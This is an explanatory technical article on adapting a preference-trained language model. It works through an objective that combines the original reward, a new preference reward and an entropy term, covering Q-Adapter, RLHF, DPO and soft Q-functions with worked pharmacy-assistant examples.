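# Customising Language Models with the Sum of Their Original Reward, a New Preference Reward and an Entropy Term

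## Rewards, entropy and preference training in language models

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of existing text. Before release, they usually train it further to produce answers that people or automatic checks score highly. This score is called a *reward*. Anyone who later adapts the model for their own purpose has to add new behaviour without damaging what it already does well. One way is to maximise a weighted sum of the original reward, a new reward learned from people's preferences, and an entropy term, which measures the randomness of the model's outputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known method of this kind in *Q-Adapter* and tested it on Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

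Suppose a pharmacy chain downloads an assistant whose developer trained it to be helpful. The assistant answers nearly every question directly. The chain is happy with that when a customer asks how to store eye drops, but when two medicines might interact it would like the assistant to send people to a pharmacist more often. The downloaded assistant is the *original model*, and the more cautious one that the chain hopes to end up with is the *customised model*. Li and colleagues use a similar example, a helpful model that should become harmless as well. (They call the original model "pre-trained", although it has already been through preference training.)

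### Writing an answer as a sequence of decisions

The pieces of text are *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with maximising reward. To apply it, researchers treat writing an answer as a chain of decisions. The text so far, including the customer's question, is the *state*, and the next token is the *action*. The model is the *policy*, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, which gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$.

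Text generation has a very simple environment compared with most reinforcement learning problems. Its transitions are deterministic, unlike those of a robot that may slip when it takes a step. If the model picks the token "Ask", the next state is always the old text with "Ask" added to the end, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker or reaches a maximum length.

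The reward can apply to each token, written $r(s,a)$, or to the whole response, written $r(x,y)$ for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Developers mostly score whole responses, so the model receives no reward until it picks the last token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the standard method learns its reward as if the whole response were a single action, but then optimises the model token by token. The two views are consistent if the response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. Reinforcement learning often also shrinks later rewards by a discount factor, but language-model training usually doesn't, and neither do the formulas below.

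### Entropy and KL divergence

*Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$\mathcal H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

In a simplified example, a customer asks whether two tablets are safe together, and the model's next token can only be "Yes" or "Ask" (as in "Ask a pharmacist"). If the original model gives these tokens probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, its entropy is $0.8\times0.223 + 0.2\times1.609 = 0.50$, using natural logarithms. Equal probabilities would give 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes. A model that always answered "Yes" would have an entropy of zero.

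The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares two models:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}.$$

If the customised model gives each of the two outcomes a probability of 0.5, its divergence from the original is $0.5\log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.2) = 0.22$. Swapping the two models gives 0.19, so the divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it "KL distance". The divergence is zero only when the two models agree exactly.

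The order of the two models in the KL divergence affects the size of the penalty. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, preference training normally puts the new model first, which makes the penalty large wherever the new model often writes something that the original model almost never wrote. If the original model had given "Ask" a probability of only 0.001, the same move to even odds would have produced a penalty of 2.76 instead of 0.22.

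An entropy bonus and a KL penalty both discourage a model from putting all its probability on one answer. They differ when the reference model already puts nearly all its probability on one answer, because the KL penalty then favours keeping that concentration, while the entropy bonus still favours spreading the probability out.

### Soft Q-functions

If reward is all that counts, there is no reason to randomise: the model may as well take the best token every time. *Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning adds a bonus for entropy at every step and maximises

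$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big],$$

where the *entropy weight* $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts against reward. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, developed a learning algorithm for this objective and tried it on simulated swimming and walking robots. One of their reasons for wanting randomness bears on customisation. A robot that has learned many ways of moving forward is a better starting point for learning a particular gait than one that has learned a single way.

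To choose a token well, one needs to know what it leads to. The *soft Q-function* $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for choosing token $a$ in context $s$, plus the expected sum of all later rewards and entropy bonuses if the model carries on optimally. (The entropy of the current choice is left out, because the choice has already happened.) When reward arrives only at the end of the answer, the soft Q-function is what passes it back to the tokens that made a good ending likely. The *soft value* of a context sums up what all its possible tokens offer:

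$$V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big).$$

Since the transitions are deterministic, the two are tied together by $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$, where $s'$ is the context with $a$ appended and a finished answer has a value of zero. Haarnoja and colleagues state the result on which much of what follows rests:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\Big) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

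The optimal policy gives each token a probability proportional to the exponential of the ratio of its soft Q-value to the entropy weight. The soft value only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose "Yes" has a soft Q-value of 2 and "Ask" has a soft Q-value of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the optimal model says "Yes" 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and falls to 55% with $\alpha = 5$. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the probability of "Yes" approaches 100%. The soft value at $\alpha = 1$ is 2.31, slightly higher than the Q-value of "Yes", because it includes the entropy bonus for keeping both options open.

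Language models already pick tokens by a formula of this form. They compute a score for each token, the *logit*, and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising. Rafailov and colleagues conclude from this that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward, with its logits as the soft Q-values, though that reward need not be sensible.

### From preference pairs to a trained model

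The pharmacy chain's pharmacists can pick the better of two answers to the same question, even though nobody at the chain can write down a formula for the right amount of caution. Each judgement produces a *preference pair*, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

Getting from choices to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of their difference in reward:

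$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and we cannot infer the constant from preference data. The model is a rough approximation. It cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it treats disagreement between judges as noise around a single shared reward.

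A *reward model* is a network that learns $r$ from such pairs. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. They can then train the language model itself to earn high rewards, which is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern for RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written, fitted a reward model to rankings of four to nine answers per prompt, and optimised the language model against that reward model. Their labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the signal was noisy, but labellers still preferred the largest resulting model's outputs to those of GPT-3 in 85%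 of comparisons.

A reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, and a language model under optimisation will drift to wherever the scores are high, deserved or not. RLHF therefore includes a penalty for leaving the neighbourhood of a *reference model*, normally the model as it stood when this stage of training began. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

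and it has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The reference model's probabilities stay in place and the reward tilts them. Treat "Yes" and "Ask" as complete answers, start from 0.8 and 0.2, and let a new reward favour "Ask" by 1. With $\beta = 1$ the probability of "Ask" goes from 20% to 40%. With $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches 65%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ there is practically nothing left of "Yes".

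Expanding the logarithm in the KL penalty splits it into an entropy bonus with weight $\beta$ and an extra reward of $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for each token. So RLHF with a KL penalty is maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with a modified reward, which Li and colleagues prove and then build on. A model that RLHF has trained to its optimum therefore has the $\exp(Q/\alpha)$ form, although real training runs stop short of the optimum.

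In 2023 a shortcut appeared that skips the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the optimal policy backwards. Up to a constant for each prompt, the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the Bradley-Terry model ignores such constants. Putting this expression in place of the reward gives a loss that involves only the language model and its reference:

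$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Training on this loss, known as *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with their probabilities under the reference model. It doesn't require sampling new answers during training. DPO would be the obvious method for the pharmacy chain to try first, with the downloaded assistant as the reference model.

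### Adapters, forgetting and what a customiser lacks

Retraining every weight of a large model and storing a full copy for every customer are both expensive. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed freezing the original weights and learning a small correction. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted layer uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The *rank* $r$ is a small number unrelated to reward. If $W_0$ is a square matrix of width 12,288, the size in GPT-3, it has about 151 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have under 100,000 at rank 4. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. LoRA reduced the file stored for each customised version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

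A *LoRA adapter* leaves the old weights unchanged, but the model's outputs depend on the sum of those weights and the adapter's, so training the adapter can still cause *forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities or behaviour during later training. For example, the pharmacy's assistant might get worse at explaining how to store eye drops as it learns to say "Ask a pharmacist". Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some reading-comprehension and translation tests. They greatly reduced the loss by mixing text from the original training data into the new training.

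The chain cannot copy that remedy because it does not have the data. Lambert notes that much fine-tuning for applications now starts from models that have already had extensive preference training, and that the developers of the most complex models have not published full details of their training. One exception is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, which comes with data and intermediate versions from each stage.

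The original reward model is just as hard to obtain. A developer who used DPO may never have had a separate one. Other developers have several. By 2026 some were training specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and distilling them into the single model they released. No single reward scored that model's answers throughout its training, so its "original reward" is an idealisation, a reward for which the finished model would be optimal. The chain does have the model itself, so it can compute the probability of any token in any context.

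## The objective and its three terms

The pharmacy chain would like its assistant to stay good at what it already does well and also to follow the pharmacists' judgement. Li and colleagues combine the two wishes into one quantity to maximise:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\Big(r_2(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\, r_1(s_t,a_t)+\tilde\alpha\,\mathcal H_t\Big)\Big].$$

Here $r_1$ is the *original reward*, which the original model learned to maximise, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The *new reward* $r_2$ represents the pharmacists' preferences. In the last term, $\mathcal H_t$ is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at step $t$, and $\tilde\alpha$ is the entropy weight. $T$ is the maximum length of an answer. The discount factor $\gamma$ comes from the general theory. Li and colleagues set it to 1 in their experiments, so it has no effect there.

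The expectation is over prompts and the answers the customised model generates. The original reward therefore has to score new answers, including ones the original model would almost never have given.

The new reward, $r_2$, has no weight of its own because multiplying all three terms by the same positive number leaves the best model unchanged, so one weight can be fixed at 1. Fixing the weight of the new reward is convenient because the Bradley-Terry model already ties the scale of $r_2$ to how often people prefer one answer to another.

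### Removing one term at a time

Suppose for now that we know both rewards. A customer asks about two medicines, and the only possible answers are again "Yes" and "Ask". The original reward is 1.39 higher for "Yes" than for "Ask". With an entropy weight of 1, this difference gives the original model's probabilities of 80% for "Yes" and 20% for "Ask". The new reward is 1 higher for "Ask". When $\lambda$ and $\tilde\alpha$ are both 1, the optimal model behaves as follows.

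| Objective | Probability of "Ask" |
|---|---|
| All three terms | 40% |
| Without the original reward | 73% |
| Without the new reward | 20% |
| Without entropy | 0% |

Dropping the original reward can make answers to other questions worse, even though it looks harmless in this example, where the chain did want more caution. If the pharmacists only compared answers about interacting medicines, $r_2$ may be the same for every answer about eye drops. Only the entropy term then affects the optimum, which gives every token equal probability and so produces gibberish. Real training starts from the original model and stops long before that point, but it can still do a lot of damage.

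Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, measured this damage on simulated robots, where the original reward is a known formula. One robot had learned to run as fast as possible, and the new reward penalised it for bending a joint in its hind leg, as if the motor there were faulty. Training on the new reward alone reduced the joint's average angle from 0.54 to 0.16, but the running reward fell from about 5,900 to −1,150. When they added a term standing in for the original reward, the angle fell only to 0.36, but the running reward stayed above 5,800. The term doesn't guarantee a good result. On a hopping robot, none of the customised versions matched the untouched original on the sum of the two rewards.

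Without the new reward, and with these weights, the best model is simply the original one.

Without the entropy term, the model always gives the answer with the highest total reward. That answer is still "Yes", because the original reward favours "Yes" by 1.39 and the new reward favours "Ask" by only 1, so the pharmacists' preference has no effect. If the new reward favoured "Ask" by 1.5, the model would never say "Yes". With the entropy term, the model shifts gradually from "Yes" to "Ask" as the new preference gets stronger.

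The entropy bonus also has to apply at every step of the answer. Wang and colleagues point out that common implementations of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind much of RLHF, credit each decision with its own entropy but not with that of later steps. Including the later steps raised the running robot's average reward from about 3,300 to 5,000 but made no real difference on a four-legged robot.

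Removing both the original reward and the entropy term leaves plain reward maximisation. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that a model rewarded only for avoiding toxic language may end up repeating one nonsensical but non-toxic sentence.

### From melodies to language models

An early form of this objective comes from work on music. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, started from a recurrent neural network that predicted the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered, and networks of this type tend to repeat the same note too often. The researchers wanted to impose some rules of music theory without erasing what the network had learned from real melodies. They kept a frozen copy of the network and trained a second copy on the reward

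$$r(s,a)=\log p(a\mid s)+\frac{r_T(s,a)}{c},$$

where $p$ is the frozen copy's probability for the note, $r_T$ is the score for obeying the rules, and $c$ sets how much the rules count. A note earned a high reward if it obeyed the rules and was also likely in real music. In a listening study, people found the resulting melodies more pleasing than those of the original network. Jaques and colleagues also used the method to generate descriptions of drug-like molecules, and a larger share of them were chemically valid.

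Their simplest version had no entropy term. It learned to play the single best note in every position, so they had to add randomness afterwards by sampling notes according to their Q-values. Two other versions penalised KL divergence from the frozen copy, which adds an entropy term to the objective and so rewards randomness during training. One of these learned only a correction to the frozen copy's log-probabilities and added the two when composing. Q-Adapter later did the same with text.

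*Sequence Tutor* treated the frozen network's log-probability as a record of what melodies are usually like, and didn't interpret it as a sign of a hidden reward. *Residual Q-Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2023) did interpret a policy's log-probability that way. It studied policies that imitate human demonstrations, for example in driving, and later have to meet an extra requirement while still driving like a person. The paper named this problem *policy customisation*.

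Earlier methods often added an imitation term to the training objective as a heuristic. Li, Tang and colleagues instead assumed that the demonstrators were maximising some reward $r$, with a little randomness, and trained the new policy on $\omega r+r_R$, where $r_R$ is the reward for the extra requirement. The weight $\omega$, which corresponds to $\lambda$ here, therefore sets how much of the demonstrators' reward to give up for a given gain on the requirement.

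Nobody knew $r$. One option was to infer it from behaviour, using *inverse reinforcement learning*, and then train on the sum in the ordinary way. The researchers avoided this because practical methods for inferring a reward this way have to optimise a policy and a reward together, which can work poorly. Instead, they found a way to use the old policy's probabilities in place of $r$.

Li and colleagues brought this objective to language models in 2024 with Q-Adapter, and made two changes. Their original model was trained with RLHF instead of by imitating demonstrations, and they learned $r_2$ indirectly from preference pairs instead of supplying a formula for it.

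### What the original reward is

Real training stops short of the optimum, so the reward the developer used can differ from the one for which the finished model is optimal. For example, the developer may have penalised invented dosages while the assistant still produces some. The customiser can access only the reward that fits the finished model, so keeping the original reward also preserves the model's remaining bad behaviour. What $r_1$ contains depends on how the developer trained the model.

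**Models trained with a KL penalty.** Splitting the penalty into an entropy bonus and an extra reward, as Li and colleagues do, gives these models the original reward

$$r_1(s,a)=r_\phi(s,a)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s),$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $\alpha$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose that $\alpha$ was 0.5, that the reference model answered "Yes" 60% of the time and that training raised this to 80%. The original reward then favours "Yes" by 0.69. Of this, 0.49 comes from the reward model and 0.20 from the reference model.

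The second part matters a great deal in practice because the reference model has learned grammar, facts and style from an enormous amount of text, and its log-probabilities carry that into $r_1$. Because of this part, even if the developer published its reward model, the chain would also need the reference model and $\alpha$ to reconstruct $r_1$.

**Models trained with DPO.** Here DPO's implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, takes the place of the reward model's score, with $\pi_1$ as the finished model. Adding the reference model's share, $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, cancels the reference model and leaves

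$$r_1(x,y)=\beta\log\pi_1(y\mid x)+\text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

So the chain can compute $r_1$ up to scale without the reference model, but separating out the part of $r_1$ that came from the developer's preference data requires it. That part can be very different from the rest. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model in this way to tell correct from incorrect tours of a graph that visit every point once. The ratio $\pi_1/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ ranked 99% of unseen pairs correctly, but the model didn't produce a single correct tour when it had to write them itself. Correct tours had been so improbable before training that the preference it learned didn't show up in its own answers.

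**Models trained only to predict the next token.** Nobody gave these models a reward at all, so the only option is to infer one from their behaviour. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, a paper with the same first author as Q-Adapter, showed how to do this without further training. They started from a form of inverse reinforcement learning that looks for the soft Q-function under which the training text is most likely. Because logits can serve as soft Q-values, next-token prediction has already solved this problem. The reward follows by subtracting the soft value of the next context:

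$$\hat r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s')=\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-V(s').$$

When the reward is summed over a whole answer, the values of the intermediate contexts cancel, because each is added once and subtracted once. The sum is $\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$, where $V(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. DPO gives the same expression. For all three kinds of training, the original reward equals the model's own log-probability, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, provided that the model is optimal for that reward.

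The meaning of the original reward depends on the training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that the derivation assumes these data are near-optimal expert demonstrations. That is plausible for carefully written answers, but much less so for text collected from the web. A model trained only on web text has an original reward for resembling web text.

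### How much of the original reward we can recover

A model's probabilities do not completely determine its reward. Rafailov and colleagues use the standard result that the optimal model stays the same if we add $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward of every token, where $\Phi$ is any function of the context, and $s$ and $s'$ are the contexts before and after the token. For example, a reward could include a bonus of 5 for starting an answer with "Ask" and a deduction of 5 for whatever token comes next, and no one could detect this from the model's behaviour. We can recover how much better one complete answer is than another to the same prompt, but not at which token the reward arrives, or whether one prompt offers more reward than another.

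For this reason Li, Xu and colleagues bound only the error in the preferences that the reward predicts, and make no claim about the reward's true size. The error is at most $\alpha H\varepsilon/2$, where $H$ is the length of the answer and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any token's log-probability. This bound is weak for long answers. With $\alpha=1$, 500 tokens and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, it is 2.5, but the error cannot exceed 1.

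Their experiments are more informative. They used the recovered reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, to pick the better of two answers in a test called RM-Bench. It was right 70.2% of the time, against 70.1% for the best of four purpose-built reward models. But the average hides large differences. Accuracy was 91% on safety and 85% on chat, but only 57% on mathematics and 53% on code, where guessing would give 50%. The chain could probably count on $r_1$ to preserve its assistant's tone and its refusals. I would be more doubtful about correctness. (An "Instruct" model has also been through training after next-token prediction on raw text, so the test doesn't show what a purely pre-trained model's reward is like.)

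The recovered reward also depends on the model's instructions. Li, Xu and colleagues tested the same model with different system prompts on preferences from different fields. It matched academic preferences 77% of the time with a prompt for academic writing, and 30% of the time with a prompt for entertainment. The system prompt is part of the context $s$, so a chain that rewrites its system prompt also changes the original reward it is meant to keep.

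Another weakness of $r_1$ is that it depends on exact wording. Razin and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the same preference pairs. One had a separate output for the score, and the other used the ratio of probabilities, as DPO does. The ratio was usually less accurate when the test answers were paraphrased or translated, although it did as well or better on mathematics and code. They explain that raising the ratio model's score for one answer may not raise the score of another answer with the same meaning, and may even lower it. They studied ratios, but plain log-probabilities also depend on the exact tokens. If the original assistant often wrote "Ask a pharmacist" and never "Check with your chemist", $r_1$ will penalise the second phrase heavily, even though the advice is the same.

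A model that maximises log-probability alone also tends towards the most predictable text. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) calls this a triviality bias and proposes a correction. In the customisation objective, the entropy term favours less predictable text. Predictable text is not always bad, however. When Li, Xu and colleagues trained a mathematics model on its own recovered reward, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

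Researchers can also fit an explicit reward to a model's outputs. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) does this for models trained with RLHF, using a weighted sum of text features as the reward. Its training loss adds a penalty for any reward that ranks toxic text above harmless text. The penalty builds in an expectation that the developer preferred harmless text, which a customiser may not be able to check.

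Q-Adapter assumes that the original model was trained with human feedback. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave models with only supervised training to future work. The mathematics applies more generally, since every language model is optimal for some reward, and residual Q-learning began with policies that only imitated demonstrations. The assumption matters more for whether the original reward is worth keeping. A well-trained assistant's reward is high for helpful answers, whereas the reward of a model trained only on web text is high for likely continuations, and a customiser may want to keep much less of it.

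### Why two unknown weights become one

The original model's probabilities don't determine the scale of its reward. "Yes" is four times as likely as "Ask", so the original reward is higher for "Yes" by $\alpha_1\log 4$, or $1.39\,\alpha_1$, where $\alpha_1$ is the entropy weight from the original training. A gap of 1.39 with $\alpha_1=1$ and a gap of 0.139 with $\alpha_1=0.1$ produce the same model. Developers rarely publish $\alpha_1$, and a model trained only on next-token prediction has no true value of $\alpha_1$.

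The customisation objective multiplies the gap by $\lambda$, which gives $1.39\,\lambda\alpha_1$. The two unknowns only ever appear as a product. Li, Tang and colleagues therefore treated the product as a single setting to tune, and Q-Adapter does the same with

$$\alpha_0=\lambda\alpha_1.$$

This is the *retention weight*. A larger value keeps the customised model closer to what the original reward favours. Since $\alpha_1$ is positive, raising $\alpha_0$ always raises $\lambda$, even though the value of $\lambda$ is unknown. Li and colleagues used $\alpha_0=0.01$ in most of their experiments. This gives $\lambda=0.1$ if the original entropy weight was 0.1, and $\lambda=1$ if it was 0.01, in which case the two rewards count equally.

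The drawback is that a customiser can no longer specify that the old reward should count twice as much as the new one. But $\alpha_0$ can be interpreted directly. Suppose one answer is 100 times less likely than another under the original model. At $\alpha_0=0.01$, the less likely answer loses $0.01\times\log 100=0.046$ in the objective. The new reward cancels this loss if it favours that answer by 0.046, which under the Bradley-Terry model means people prefer it only 51% of the time.

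### The other "pretraining" term

Li and colleagues describe $r_1$ as the reward "used to pre-train the LLM", which invites confusion with a term in the objective of Ouyang and colleagues. To mix GPT-3's original training text into RLHF, they added

$$\kappa\,\mathbb E_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

to the usual reward and KL penalty. Here $z$ is a passage from that text and $\kappa$ is a weight. (They write $\gamma$ for this weight, but it has nothing to do with discounting.) The term is ordinary next-token prediction.

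The original reward and the term that Ouyang and colleagues added are both meant to prevent forgetting, and both involve log-probabilities, but they apply to different text. Ouyang and colleagues' term raises the new model's probability of existing passages, so it requires access to the training data. The original reward scores answers that the customised model writes, and the customiser can compute it, up to scale, from the original model alone.

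The next-token term and the original reward also preserve different things. If the chain could obtain the text on which its assistant was first trained, adding the next-token term would help the assistant remain good at predicting web pages and books. It would do little to preserve the habit of answering customers directly, which the assistant learned later. The original reward covers that habit because the reward comes from the assistant as the chain downloaded it.

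## Replacing the unknown original reward with the original model's probabilities

If the downloaded assistant is optimal for its original reward $r_1$, its log-probability for a complete answer equals $r_1$ up to a scale and a constant that depends on the prompt. This is enough for the pharmacy chain to compare two answers to the same prompt. But to customise the assistant, the chain has to compare whole models, most of them far from optimal, on an objective that includes $r_1$. The log-probability can replace $r_1$ only if the resulting objective ranks all of these models correctly.

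### From tokens to answers

Take the formula for the recovered reward of a token, put the discount factor back in and solve for the log-probability. If the original model is optimal, this gives

$$\alpha_1\log\pi_1(a\mid s)=r_1(s,a)+\gamma V_1(s')-V_1(s).$$

For a single token, the log-probability is a poor guide to the reward, because it also includes the change in what the rest of the answer can offer. Suppose the assistant has only three possible answers, each two tokens long, and receives its whole reward at the end. With $\alpha_1=1$ and no discounting, the optimal model has these log-probabilities:

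| Answer | Original reward | First token | Second token | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, always" | 2 | −0.24 | −0.31 | −0.55 |
| "Yes, usually" | 1 | −0.24 | −1.31 | −1.55 |
| "Ask us" | 1 | −1.55 | 0 | −1.55 |

"Yes" earns no reward of its own, but choosing it rules out "Ask us". This lowers the soft value from 2.55 to 2.31, so "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.24. "Ask" has a much lower log-probability because the only answer left after it has a reward of 1. Over a whole answer, however, the reward in every row is higher than the total log-probability by 2.55, the soft value of the prompt.

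The same happens with answers of any length, because the intermediate soft values cancel in the sum and only that of the prompt is left:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}r_1(s_t,a_t)=\alpha_1\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)+V_1(x).$$

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) derives a version of this for models trained with a KL penalty. For these models, the log-ratios between the trained model and its reference add up to the reward model's score minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If we move the reference model's log-probabilities to the same side as the score, they become part of $r_1$ and we get the equation above.

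### Why the constant does no harm

Multiplying by $\lambda$ and substituting into the customisation objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\big(r_2(s_t,a_t)+\alpha_0\log\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)+\tilde\alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_x[V_1(x)],$$

where $\alpha_0=\lambda\alpha_1$ is the retention weight. The chain doesn't know the last term, but doesn't need it. Prompts come from customers, so the term is the same whichever model answers them.

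Only the original model has to be optimal for this replacement to work. The equation holds for each answer, and therefore for any mixture of answers a candidate model might produce. Two half-trained versions of the assistant will rank in the same order whether the chain scores them with $\lambda r_1$ or with $\alpha_0\log\pi_1$. If a LoRA adapter is too small to represent the best customised model, the best model it can represent is still the same under both scores.

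Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to a reward, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any bounded function $\Phi$ of the context, also shifts the value of every other policy by the same amount, so a policy within some small distance of the optimum under one reward is equally close to it under the other. Replacing $r_1$ by $\alpha_1\log\pi_1$ is the case where $\Phi$ is the original model's soft value. (Their theorems assume a discount factor below 1, but Rafailov and colleagues proved the one-to-one match between rewards and soft Q-functions for undiscounted text generation.)

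The replacement may even make learning easier. A reward at the end of an answer doesn't show which token earned it, whereas $\log\pi_1$ gives a score at every token. In the table, "Ask" gets its low score immediately. Adamczyk and colleagues tested the corresponding change on small mazes. They solved the task of reaching one corner, used its soft values to adjust the reward for reaching another corner, and needed fewer iterations than with the unadjusted reward. The reduction was larger in larger mazes. They computed these solutions exactly, with full knowledge of the maze, so I wouldn't assume a similar reduction for a language model.

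### The KL penalty inside the objective

Splitting a KL penalty into an entropy bonus and a log-probability reward also works in reverse:

$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_1(a\mid s)\big]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_1(\cdot\mid s)\big)-\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)).$$

Substituting this and leaving out the constant turns the quantity to maximise into

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}\big(r_2(s_t,a_t)-\alpha_0\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)+(\tilde\alpha-\alpha_0)\,\mathcal H(\pi)\big)\Big],$$

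where the divergence and the entropy are those of the next-token probabilities in context $s_t$. The retention weight is therefore the weight of a KL penalty for departing from the original model. Whatever is left of the entropy weight after subtracting $\alpha_0$ acts as an ordinary entropy bonus, or as an entropy penalty if $\alpha_0$ is the larger of the two.

When $\alpha_0=\tilde\alpha$, the entropy term disappears and the objective is exactly that of RLHF, with the original model as the reference. We can check this on the earlier two-answer example, where the original reward is 1.386 for "Yes" and 0 for "Ask", the new reward is 1 for "Ask", and every weight is 1.

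| Candidate's probability of "Ask" | Both rewards plus entropy | New reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.809 | 0.200 |
| 40% | 1.905 | 0.295 |
| 50% | 1.886 | 0.277 |
| 90% | 1.364 | −0.246 |

The two columns differ by 1.609 in every row, apart from rounding. Both are highest at 40%, and the other candidates are in the same order in both.

So if the chain had run DPO with the downloaded assistant as the reference, it would already have been optimising a weighted sum of the old and new rewards. The original reward's weight $\lambda$ would have been $\beta/\alpha_1$, where $\beta$ is the KL weight and $\alpha_1$ is the original entropy weight. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha_1=0.05$, the original reward counts twice as much as the new one. The chain would not have known this weighting, because it doesn't know $\alpha_1$.

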